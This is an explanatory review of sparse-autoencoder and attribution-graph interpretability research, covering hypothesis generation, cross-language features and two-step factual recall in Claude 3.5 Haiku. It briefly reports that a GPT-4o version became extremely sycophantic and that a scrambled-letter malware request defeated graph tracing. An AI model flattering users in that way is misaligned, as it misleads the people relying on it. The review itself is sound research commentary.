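HypotheSAEs lost one comparison of overall prediction, on Yelp, where its hypotheses explained 76% of the variance in ratings and HypoGeniC's explained 78%. But HypoGeniC's best predictors included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. The SAE hypotheses mentioned food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest business practices. This is a small example of the defenders' point that a researcher can learn less from the method with the better score.

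The paper also works out how accurate a label has to be. Call the difference in average outcome between texts that activate a latent and texts that don't S(latent), and define S(label) in the same way for texts that do and don't fit the label. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

S(label) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − m) / q

Here m is the smaller of the share of latent-activating texts that fit the label and the share of label-fitting texts that activate the latent. Similarly, q is the smaller of the share of all texts that don't activate the latent and the share that don't fit the label.

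In an invented example, a latent is active on 10% of headlines. Those headlines beat their alternatives 68% of the time and the rest do so 48% of the time, so S(latent) is 0.20. If the label also fits 10% of headlines and both measures of agreement are 0.9, then δ = 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, and the label must separate winners from losers by at least 0.09. If agreement falls to 0.7, δ is about 0.33 and the formula no longer guarantees any separation. The hypothesis might still be true, but only a test on new texts can show that.

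These results are good evidence that SAEs can list useful concepts, but they concern headlines, reviews and speeches, while premise 3 is about how models work. The position paper's other main example, Anthropic's attribution-graph research, does concern a model's mechanisms, but for that example Peng and colleagues rely on case studies and follow-up experiments, without a comparison like the one in the table.

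### Clusters or the model's own units

Discoveries about mechanisms raise the question of whether latents are units that the model uses. In the online discussion of DeepMind's results, where Marks objected to sparse probing as a test of SAEs, a member of the team listed three early hopes for the method: that SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply and decompose activations completely. He still thought the first hope was promising, but a weaker claim on its own.

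Sen Rajamanoharan, one of the post's lead authors, took a more modest view, comparing SAEs to clustering algorithms and other general methods for finding structure in unlabelled data. He thought SAEs partly explained a model's activations but did not expect them to find its "true representational directions".

A clustering algorithm groups similar items. If a shop ran one on its receipts, it might find a group of customers who buy charcoal and birthday candles together. That group could be worth investigating, but a different setting might split it in two, so finding 40 groups wouldn't mean the shop has exactly 40 kinds of customer.

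Marks largely agreed, and said he had always treated SAEs as "fancy clustering" loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. Others had hoped for an exhaustive account, as part of a plan called "enumerative safety".

However, he put only about 35% of interpretability's expected value on discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He expected more from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might give the answer it represents as true, or the answer it predicts a person would believe. Whenever the person is right, the two answers are the same, so examples of correct answers can't distinguish the two mechanisms. Another participant doubted that this would happen often if people put as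 much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

Defenders who treat SAEs as clustering have to give up several inferences. A readable latent no longer shows that the model has a matching feature, and the lack of a latent doesn't show that the model lacks one. Researchers can't infer how many steps the model takes from the number of latents in an explanation, since another dictionary might divide the same computation differently. They also can't use a dictionary to certify that a model contains nothing dangerous. And if SAEs have no special access to the model's units, they have to be judged against every other way of generating ideas. Rajamanoharan said it was unclear whether SAEs were better for generating ideas than methods that need only a model's outputs, or that avoid the large initial effort of training a dictionary.

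Some defenders don't make this concession. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* presents SAEs as a way to find the concept units a language model uses, and argues that finding those units is the only way to fully understand how these models think. The post admits that SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations. As a partial remedy, it points to including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct as an error term when tracing a computation. If the error term has a large effect on the answer, the researcher knows the SAE is missing something important, but not what it is.

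The defense is probably better off conceding that current dictionaries have not found the model's true units. Claiming otherwise depends on future dictionaries being much better, but a particular discovery can be accepted now if someone has confirmed it by other means.

### Four objections and the replies to them

Nanda objected that most of the successes of SAEs on downstream tasks were niche or contrived, or "just in the domain of discovery", and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Marks blamed the difficulty partly on poor choices of task. He also thought that when an obvious method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, including SAEs, rather than of SAEs in particular.

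A broader reply is that basic science often takes a long time to produce useful results. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers six objections to the field. Potts also co-wrote AxBench, so he is hardly an uncritical supporter of SAEs. He answers the objection that networks are too complex to understand by noting that biologists study systems they did not build and are not discouraged. Some people think engineering can proceed without theory, and he replies that structural engineers need models of wind shear. He also rejects the idea that interpretability is by definition only analysis, since some of its methods can improve models directly.

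He also disputes that it has produced no improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, attention components that help models continue repeated patterns, later led to better designs for another type of language model. He answers the argument that scaling simple methods always beats human insight with the example of position encodings, which represent the order of a model's tokens. Studying their limits led researchers to designs that scale better.

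Potts concedes that he has no success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internals to find or fix it. His examples give reasons to be patient with interpretability, but none of the improvements he lists came from an SAE, so they don't show that SAEs deserve the same patience.

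Another objection is that defenders pick out the successes afterwards. Peng and colleagues drew their line between known and unknown concepts after seeing which results fell on each side. But that distinction also predicts that SAEs will keep losing new tests of detection and start winning fair contests of discovery. Researchers can also select results within a study, by trying many prompts and publishing the ones that gave a clear story. Movva and colleagues avoid this by reporting all 60 hypotheses, including the 15 that failed. A case study with no count of failed attempts can show that a mechanism exists, but it is little evidence of how often the method works.

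A third worry, that "discovery" is too vague to be proved wrong, predates the current work on language-model SAEs. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt argue that interpretability relies too much on intuition about individual examples, which can create an illusion of progress and sometimes has. A plausible label is easy to believe when it appears beside a few well-chosen texts. If the label then fails a test, a defender can say that the model's concept differs slightly from the human one, which may be true but can excuse almost any failure.

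Peng and colleagues reply that people can test a concept once they have found it. This works for individual findings if someone says beforehand what result would count against them. It works less well for the general claim that dictionaries are good at discovery, because a defender can drop each failed finding and keep the general claim unless someone tries another method on the same task and compares the results.

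Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ran such a comparison and found that a method that used less compute did better. They suggest thinking of an SAE as a "lossy database", a compressed copy of the activations it was trained on, and ask what happens if researchers keep the activations instead. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B with the text around each one. To interpret a new activation, a language model looks up similar ones, reads their texts and guesses a theme. HARP then averages the activations that fit the theme into a direction, removes that direction from the new activation and searches again with the remainder.

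The researchers gave HARP and a pipeline built on Gemma Scope the average activation for each of 200 bills and 200 Wikipedia passages, but not the text, and asked each method for five main concepts. A judge model compared the answers with the text and with concepts people had written. On both datasets, HARP covered more of the main concepts, and the concepts it gave were more important. They were also more specific, while the SAE's tended to be vague.

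The bills and passages come from datasets that Movva and colleagues had used, but the tests differed. Movva and colleagues trained a small SAE for each dataset and judged hypotheses by whether they predicted an outcome. Balasubramanian and Feizi used a general SAE that someone else had trained, and judged whether the concepts described a passage. HARP did poorly on the bills until they added legal documents to its database. They count this flexibility as an advantage, since an SAE would need retraining, but it also means that they adjusted only HARP for the test. More importantly, finding a passage's topics is a limited kind of discovery, because anyone could find them by reading the passage. The experiment didn't test whether either method could explain how the model gets from an input to an answer.

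Other evidence points the other way. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to compare collections of text. It was co-written by Smith and Nanda, from the DeepMind team that had cut back its SAE research. The method records which latents fire in each document and looks for those that are much more common in one collection. It found, for example, that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. A judge model checked the proposed differences, and those found with the SAE were larger on average than those proposed by language models alone.

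Jiang and colleagues then hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, while a language model found them in only some of ten shuffled versions of the data. Comparing collections with the SAE cost between a half and an eighth as much as the language-model methods, counting the use of language models but not the original training of the SAE. As in Movva and colleagues' work, the findings describe texts, some written by other models, rather than the workings of the model that read them.

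The HARP comparison tested descriptions of single activations, while Jiang and colleagues compared whole collections, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that an SAE is useful for searching many documents for many concepts at once, and less useful when a language model can look closely at a single case. Neither shows whether a cheaper method could find the mechanisms that matter most to the basic-science defense, so that has to be checked for each mechanism.

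### Four questions to ask about each discovery

A dictionary deserves more credit for a discovery when its latents led the researcher to something they weren't looking for, or ruled out what they expected, than when the researcher already suspected the answer and used latents to illustrate it. In Movva and colleagues' study, the latents came before the hypotheses, so the dictionary clearly deserves credit.

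Has the discovery passed an independent check, meaning a test that does not use the sparse autoencoder's dictionary? To check a claim about texts, researchers can label new texts. To check a claim about a mechanism, they can predict how the model will behave on new prompts, or swap activations between prompts without using latents. Turning a latent up or down gives useful evidence that its direction affects the output, but this test isn't independent because the direction came from the dictionary.

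Judging a discovery made with an SAE means asking whether it was already known and whether another method could have found it more easily. Rediscovering a known fact helps show that SAEs work but adds nothing to what people know about models. Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found the formatting quirks in their data without SAEs given more time, since Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that simpler methods could be similarly effective. When the easier method is another interpretability technique, such as studying the direction of a linear probe, Marks thinks credit should shift from SAEs to that technique.

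A finding from a few prompts may fail when the prompts are reworded or translated, or in another model. The latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" looked convincing until Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French. Even the hypotheses about headlines, which held up on thousands of new pairs, come from a single website with a distinctive style and might not apply to a newspaper.

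## Features shared across languages

A model that reads English and French could learn a separate concept of largeness for each language, or a single concept for both. Researchers using dictionaries report that large models often learn shared concepts. The basic-science defense relies on findings like this about how models work. Other researchers had already reached parts of this finding with simpler methods, so the case gives a fair idea of how much a dictionary adds.

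### A latent that fires in many languages

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. They reported that many latents respond to the same concept in several languages. Their best-known example is the latent behind the "Golden Gate" version of Claude. When they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation of any latent in each language.

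That test covered one latent with an unusually clear meaning, so it shows that shared latents exist but not how common they are. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* also objects to naming the latent after the bridge, because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this problem, in which nearly all of the latent's strongest activations are on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occur on similar bridges and other landmarks.

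### The opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese

A shared latent could still feed into separate computations for each language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a whole computation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, the unfinished sentence *The opposite of "small" is "* and its French and Chinese equivalents, then traced each answer with an attribution graph built from the latents of a cross-layer transcoder.

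The three graphs were very similar. At the word for "small", early latents represented its size meaning in every language. At the end of the prompt, another group of latents represented the instruction to give an antonym. Together, the two groups activated latents for saying "large". In parallel, separate latents detected the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and helped select the word for "large" in that language.

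Of the 27 latents in groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The model's representations of the three prompts were therefore more similar than the computations it used to answer them.

Lindsey and colleagues divided the computation into an operation (finding an antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language. They then tried to replace each part without disturbing the others, by suppressing one group of latents and activating another:

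| Part | Latents suppressed | Latents activated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Size meaning of "small" | Heat meaning of "hot", from an English prompt | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Cues for the original language | Cues for another language | The same answer in the other language |

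The first two swaps are the best evidence for a shared circuit. Latents taken from an English prompt changed what the model did with French and Chinese prompts, but it still answered in the language of the prompt. If each language had its own circuit for antonyms, the English latents should not have worked so well in the other two.

The swaps have weaknesses, though. To turn antonyms into synonyms, the researchers set the synonym latents to six times their strength on the original synonym prompt. The answer changed at about four times the original strength, with similar thresholds in all three languages. This similarity supports a shared mechanism, but the model doesn't normally operate at such strengths. The swaps also used the transcoder's own latents, so they aren't an independent check.

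The graphs also miss a crucial step because they treat attention as fixed. The antonym latents seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing which tokens the model's attention heads draw on, so the researchers could see that these latents matter but not trace how they produce the opposite.

The shared latents for "large" had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in the other two languages. Words in those languages depended more on extra latents for producing a word in a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle of the model is multilingual but that English is its default output language.

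### Measuring the overlap between translations

One set of prompts can't show how widespread shared latents are, so Lindsey and colleagues also compared whole paragraphs. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which latents were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated

overlap = latents active in both texts ÷ latents active in at least one

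They did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. This baseline is needed because some latents fire on almost any text, for example on commas or common sentence patterns. Here is a case with invented numbers, in which an English paragraph about coral reefs activates 200 latents in one layer:

| French text | Active in English | Active in French | In both | In at least one | Overlap |
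|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 200 | 180 | 110 | 270 | 0.41 |
| Unrelated paragraph | 200 | 180 | 50 | 330 | 0.15 |

An overlap of 0.41 here means that 55% of the latents active on the English paragraph are also active on its translation, compared with 25% for the unrelated paragraph.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. This would make sense if the early layers assemble tokens into words and the last layers turn concepts back into tokens, because both tasks depend on the language. Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. Lindsey and colleagues infer that larger models represent more of their content in a multilingual form.

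A comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend. Each model also needs its own dictionary, and the overlap depends partly on how finely a dictionary splits features. If a finer dictionary replaced 40 of the 110 shared latents in the example with separate English and French latents, 70 latents would be active in both texts and 310 in at least one. The overlap would fall from 0.41 to 0.23 even though the model hadn't changed. Comparing layers or languages within one model avoids some of this problem, though a dictionary can be finer in some layers than in others.

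*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses the same measure on Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one into the other, so researchers can change the script without changing the words. The paper reports an average overlap of 0.39 between versions of the same content, with a peak of 0.57, against 0.13 for a random baseline. If two texts activate equally many latents, 0.39 means they share about 56% of them, and 0.13 means about 23%. The average covers rewordings and changes of script as well as translations, so it doesn't measure overlap between languages alone.

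### Shared grammar

Languages mark grammar in very different ways, so it is less obvious that a model would share grammatical concepts such as plural or past tense across them. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this with SAEs on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

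For each grammatical concept and language, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations and kept the 32 latents they estimated had the most influence on the probe's output. The overlap between languages reached about 0.5, which means that two languages shared roughly 21 of their 32 latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages in the study that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was similar in the two models, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training data to develop shared grammar.

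The researchers next removed latents from Llama's activations and tested the probes again. Removing every latent that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those latents lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. This shows what the probes relied on, but a probe can read information that the model never uses.

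A translation test addresses that problem. While Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish, the researchers set a single shared latent to an unusual strength. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other two. But some concepts needed more than one latent, the strength had to be tuned for each concept and language, and some outputs were nonsense. Some latents with a large effect on a probe also had little effect on what the model wrote.

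Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on mostly English text, so the SAEs may have few latents for patterns found only in other languages. They would then have to represent French with latents learned from English, which would make the two languages look more alike than they are. The researchers checked that the SAEs reconstruct other languages well, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

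### Models trained with different amounts of English

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) avoided that concern by training their transcoders on equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They also trained the language models themselves, so they could vary the share of English in the training data from 90% to 20%, and they trained one model without any English.

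They scored each latent by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. If pₗ is the share of a latent's active passages that are in language l, the score is

H = −Σₗ pₗ ln pₗ ÷ ln 5

A latent that fires in only one language scores 0, and one that fires equally often in all five scores 1. A latent that fires only in English and French, and equally often in each, scores ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.43.

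In the 12-layer models, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. Harrasse and colleagues also saw this pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, which they had not trained. In the model without English, the score peaked in layers 5 and 6, so English can't be necessary for a shared space in the middle layers. They go further and call the shared space an architectural property, but the pattern was missing from their 4-layer models. Those models had also learned from simple children's stories instead of web text, so depth may not be the only reason.

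Attribution graphs showed that a small set of latents in the last layers determined the model's output language. Some of these fired on more than half of the tokens in their language. The researchers switched off the latents for one language and added those for another, taken from a translated prompt. This sharply raised the word in the new language in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but getting it to first place usually took more adjustments.

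The researchers also used the transcoders to study why the models still did worse in some languages. When they trained a model further on Arabic, German or Chinese, the latents changed mostly in the last layers. This suggests that the model already had the shared concepts but was bad at turning them into words. Arabic had another problem because the tokenizer often split its words into small fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble. The largest model the researchers trained had only about 178 million parameters, so the causes may be different in large models.

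### What researchers found without dictionaries

Evidence for shared representations is older than SAEs on language models. In 2020, Chi, Hewitt and Manning trained a linear probe on multilingual BERT, a language model trained on about a hundred languages, to recover the grammatical structure of sentences in one language. The probe also worked on other languages. In 2022, Stanczak and colleagues reported that probes trained on different languages used the same neurons to detect the same grammatical concepts, in multilingual BERT and a similar model.

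In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. With prompts in other languages, the middle layers of Llama 2 often favoured the English word before the last layers switched to the right language. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. Lindsey and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about Haiku.

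The closest precedent for the swaps in Haiku is *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), by Dumas and colleagues. They copied activations from one translation prompt into another. Depending on the layer, this changed either the word being translated or the output language, without changing the other. They also replaced the activations for a word with an average over several languages, and the model translated it at least as well as before. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have made the translation worse.

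In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues proposed that models represent inputs with the same meaning close together in the middle layers, across both languages and kinds of data such as code and images. They compared activations directly and found that changing them in one language or kind of data had predictable effects in another.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the antonym study using only the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model for the opposites of six words in nine languages and traced which neurons influenced the 54 answers. Hundreds of neurons tracked the language of the prompt, while tens of others tracked the word or its attribute, such as temperature, regardless of language. According to its automatic label, one neuron responds to words for "cold", including the German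 *kalter* and the Spanish *fria*.

With only nine prompts per word, some of these matches may be due to chance, and several of the neurons have labels with no obvious link to the concept. Even so, the result shows that researchers can find units for languages and concepts without training a dictionary. The experiment found no single neuron for the antonym relation that was active in every case. The relation may be spread over many neurons, a problem dictionaries are supposed to help with, or Llama may handle antonyms differently from Haiku.

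### What the dictionaries added

Lindsey and colleagues were not surprised to find shared concepts. They cite earlier reports of multilingual neurons and representations, and present their contribution as showing how such features fit together in a circuit. The dictionary gets little credit for suggesting the general claim, and more for the details:

| Claim | Evidence without a dictionary | What the dictionary added |
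|---|---|---|
| Languages share concepts in the middle layers | Probes, copied activations and neurons | Individual latents to inspect and count |
| English has a special status | Logit lens | Some of the connections that favour English output |
| Concept and output language can change separately | Copied activations | The groups of latents involved in one computation |
| The antonym operation is shared | Indirect | Swaps that work in three languages |
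| Larger models share more | None in these studies | A comparison of two models |

The first three claims therefore have independent support, most of which predates the publication by Lindsey and colleagues. Copying activations also takes much less compute than training a transcoder with 30 million latents. But it needs a pair of prompts that differ in the right way, so the researcher must already suspect that, say, word and language are separate. Attribution graphs can suggest such a division. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that track language, word and attribute because the Haiku study had already described latents of those kinds.

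The shared antonym operation is the most interesting addition and the one that most needs an independent check. Lindsey and colleagues note that their antonym and synonym latents can be understood as function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task. Other researchers had already extracted function vectors without dictionaries, by averaging activations over examples of the task. A simple test would be to extract antonym and synonym directions from English examples this way, then swap them in French and Chinese prompts. If the swap worked, it would confirm the finding, but it would also show that averaging, which takes less compute, is enough once someone knows what to look for.

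The general claim that features are shared across languages has held up in Claude, Llama, Aya and several small models, with different kinds of evidence. Claims about particular latents hold up less well, as Kantamneni and colleagues found with the latent for living rooms. In the Serbian study, latents whose labels describe a meaning missed that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as within English. They also missed it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although the words were identical, and the gap grew in deeper layers. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* concludes that the labels describe how latents behave in the languages and scripts the model saw most in training. Two translations can therefore share many latents while a particular latent with a convincing English label fails in one of them, without any indication of this in the label.

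## Attribution graphs and two-step factual recall

The basic-science defense relies on several findings from attribution graphs, including the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one antonym circuit for three languages. How far to trust these graphs depends on how researchers build them and what they leave out. A simple case is the prompt *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*, which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. A model could do the same, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

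### Building a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method on Haiku and a small 18-layer model. They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. Each latent in the transcoder reads the running total at one layer and helps to predict the MLP's output at that layer and all later ones. If xₖ is the running total at layer k, the strengths of that layer's latents are

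aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

and the predicted MLP output at layer m adds up the contributions of all latents so far:

ŷₘ = D₁ₘa₁ + D₂ₘa₂ + … + Dₘₘaₘ

E and D are learned weights, as in an SAE, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The training loss is also like an SAE's, but summed over all layers. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active on a typical token, and a relative reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active, and a relative reconstruction error of 21.7%.

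The researchers then replace the MLPs' outputs with the predictions. The resulting replacement model keeps the original's attention layers but does the rest of its computation with latents. Its errors accumulate because each layer works on inputs that earlier layers have distorted. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest tokens.

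A replacement model that disagrees with the original so often is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. *Circuit Tracing* describes two corrections. First, the researchers run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales its activations, and hold these fixed. Second, they add an error term at each token and layer, equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original only because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder missed, so this agreement is not evidence that the transcoder has captured how the model works.

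With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each latent contributes its strength multiplied by a weight that is constant for that prompt. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a latent that promotes the word "Austin":

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
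| say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error terms | | | 0.4 |
| Sum | | | 4.0 |

If the latent's threshold is 1, it is active at a strength of 4. Each contribution to its input becomes an arrow in the attribution graph. The Texas latent supplies half of the input, and error terms, which nobody can interpret, supply a tenth.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the contributions, scale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up each node's influence on the output along every path. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of this influence, which leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes.

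Hundreds of nodes can still remain. The researchers label the latents and group those that play the same role on the prompt. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but all three matter only because the word begins with D. The researchers group the latents by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

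The last step is to test the graph on the original model. The researchers suppress or activate a group of latents and check whether other latents and the output change as the graph predicts. They keep the attention patterns fixed here too.

All of this requires a trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800. Once trained, a transcoder can be used on any number of prompts.

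### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues built for the Dallas prompt, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. In parallel, latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote the names of capital cities. The Texas latents and these "say a capital" latents then raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through latents for saying "Austin". The Dallas latents also activate the "say Austin" latents without going through Texas. According to the graph, Haiku therefore takes the two steps and uses something like a memorised link at the same time.

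The groups are looser than their labels suggest. The researchers treat latents for various contexts connected with Texas, including one for Texas law and government, as a single concept of Texas. One of the "say Austin" latents is active on landmarks in central Texas, and they included it because it strongly promotes the word "Austin". These choices are subjective, but the researchers made them before running the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

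Haiku normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the "say a capital" latents hardly changed, and the most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed the "say a capital" latents instead, Haiku stopped answering with capitals. In both cases they set the latents to minus twice their normal strength instead of zero, so the effects may be larger than if the latents were absent.

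The most convincing test replaced Texas with somewhere else. The researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents from a similar prompt about a city in another state, province, country or empire:

| Latents activated | City in the other prompt | Multiplier | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
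| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so if Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, these swaps should not have produced the capitals of other places. They are good evidence that the later part of the computation can get from a place to its capital, but they don't show how much of the original answer depends on the Texas step and how much on the memorised link. Swapping in places outside the United States also required a multiplier four times as large. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places fit less naturally into a circuit that normally takes an American state as input.

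Parallel routes like these appear on almost every prompt the team studied. The 18-layer model, for example, completes *Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of* using one route that promotes sports in general and another that goes from the name to basketball. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either route had a large effect on the answer but a smaller effect on the other route.

### What the graphs leave out

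The error terms give a rough measure of how much a graph fails to explain. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80, which means that latents and tokens supplied about 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, and error terms supplied the rest. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence traceable all the way back to the prompt. It was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the answer began in error terms.

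The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because losses compound along a path. If error terms supply a fifth of the input at every step, the traceable share falls to 64% after two steps and 51% after three. This is one reason to use cross-layer transcoders, which give shorter paths. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the "telephone" graph had a similar completeness score, 0.78, but its replacement score was only 0.37.

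The errors are worse on unusual text. When the researchers gave a model a request for malware with the letters scrambled, it refused. They couldn't trace what had activated the latents for refusal, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. This problem is likely to be common when researchers use attribution graphs to study attacks on models, since attackers tend to write strange prompts.

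Fixed attention causes a different gap. As in the antonym study, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. For example, when a multiple-choice question asked when World War II ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had picked 1945 from the three dates. Ameisen and colleagues then found three latents that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these latents mattered. The rest of their explanation is largely conjecture.

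Attribution graphs can show less than older methods. When "Aunt Sally" has appeared in a text and "Aunt" appears again, the model predicts "Sally". Earlier work on induction heads explained how a model finds the right place to copy from. The attribution graph shows only that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might count as a regression.

Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the graphs for two prompts can contain different latents even when the model does the same thing on both. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but they found none. Individual latents were active on only some of the prompts, and they seemed to become more specific as the transcoder got larger.

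The team tried to get around this by calculating connections that don't depend on the prompt. For any two latents, they can multiply the directions one writes by the direction the other reads to get a fixed weight V. Many of the largest weights turned out to connect latents that are never active together, so these connections make no difference in practice. The researchers therefore adjusted each weight:

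adjusted weight = V × E[st] ÷ E[t]

where s and t are the strengths of the source and target latents and E is an average over a large body of text. If the two are never active together, E[st] is zero and the connection disappears. The adjusted connections were easier to interpret, but this method misses inhibition. A latent that reliably switches another one off will rarely be active alongside it, so the adjustment removes a connection that matters.

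Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They also say that the cases they published are successes, which show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. A method that works a quarter of the time can still lead to discoveries, because researchers can try another prompt when it fails. It is much less useful to someone who needs to explain one particular answer, such as a dangerous mistake.

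### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A more basic objection is that a transcoder could reproduce a model's activations without working the way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this could happen even if the transcoder made no errors on its training data.

Suppose the first layer of a model adds 1 to a running total when the prompt contains the word "Copenhagen". The second and third layers each double the total, raising it to 2 and then 4. A cross-layer transcoder can learn a single latent in the first layer that adds 1, 1 and 2 at the three layers, which matches the model exactly on every normal prompt. But if a researcher erases the signal just after the first layer, the model ends with 0 and the transcoder with 3, because its latent still adds 1 and 2 at the later layers.

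Something similar may have happened with the prompt *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*. Per-layer transcoders produced a graph in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the long chain of Copenhagen latents with latents in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it is inaccurate if the model does use the longer chain.

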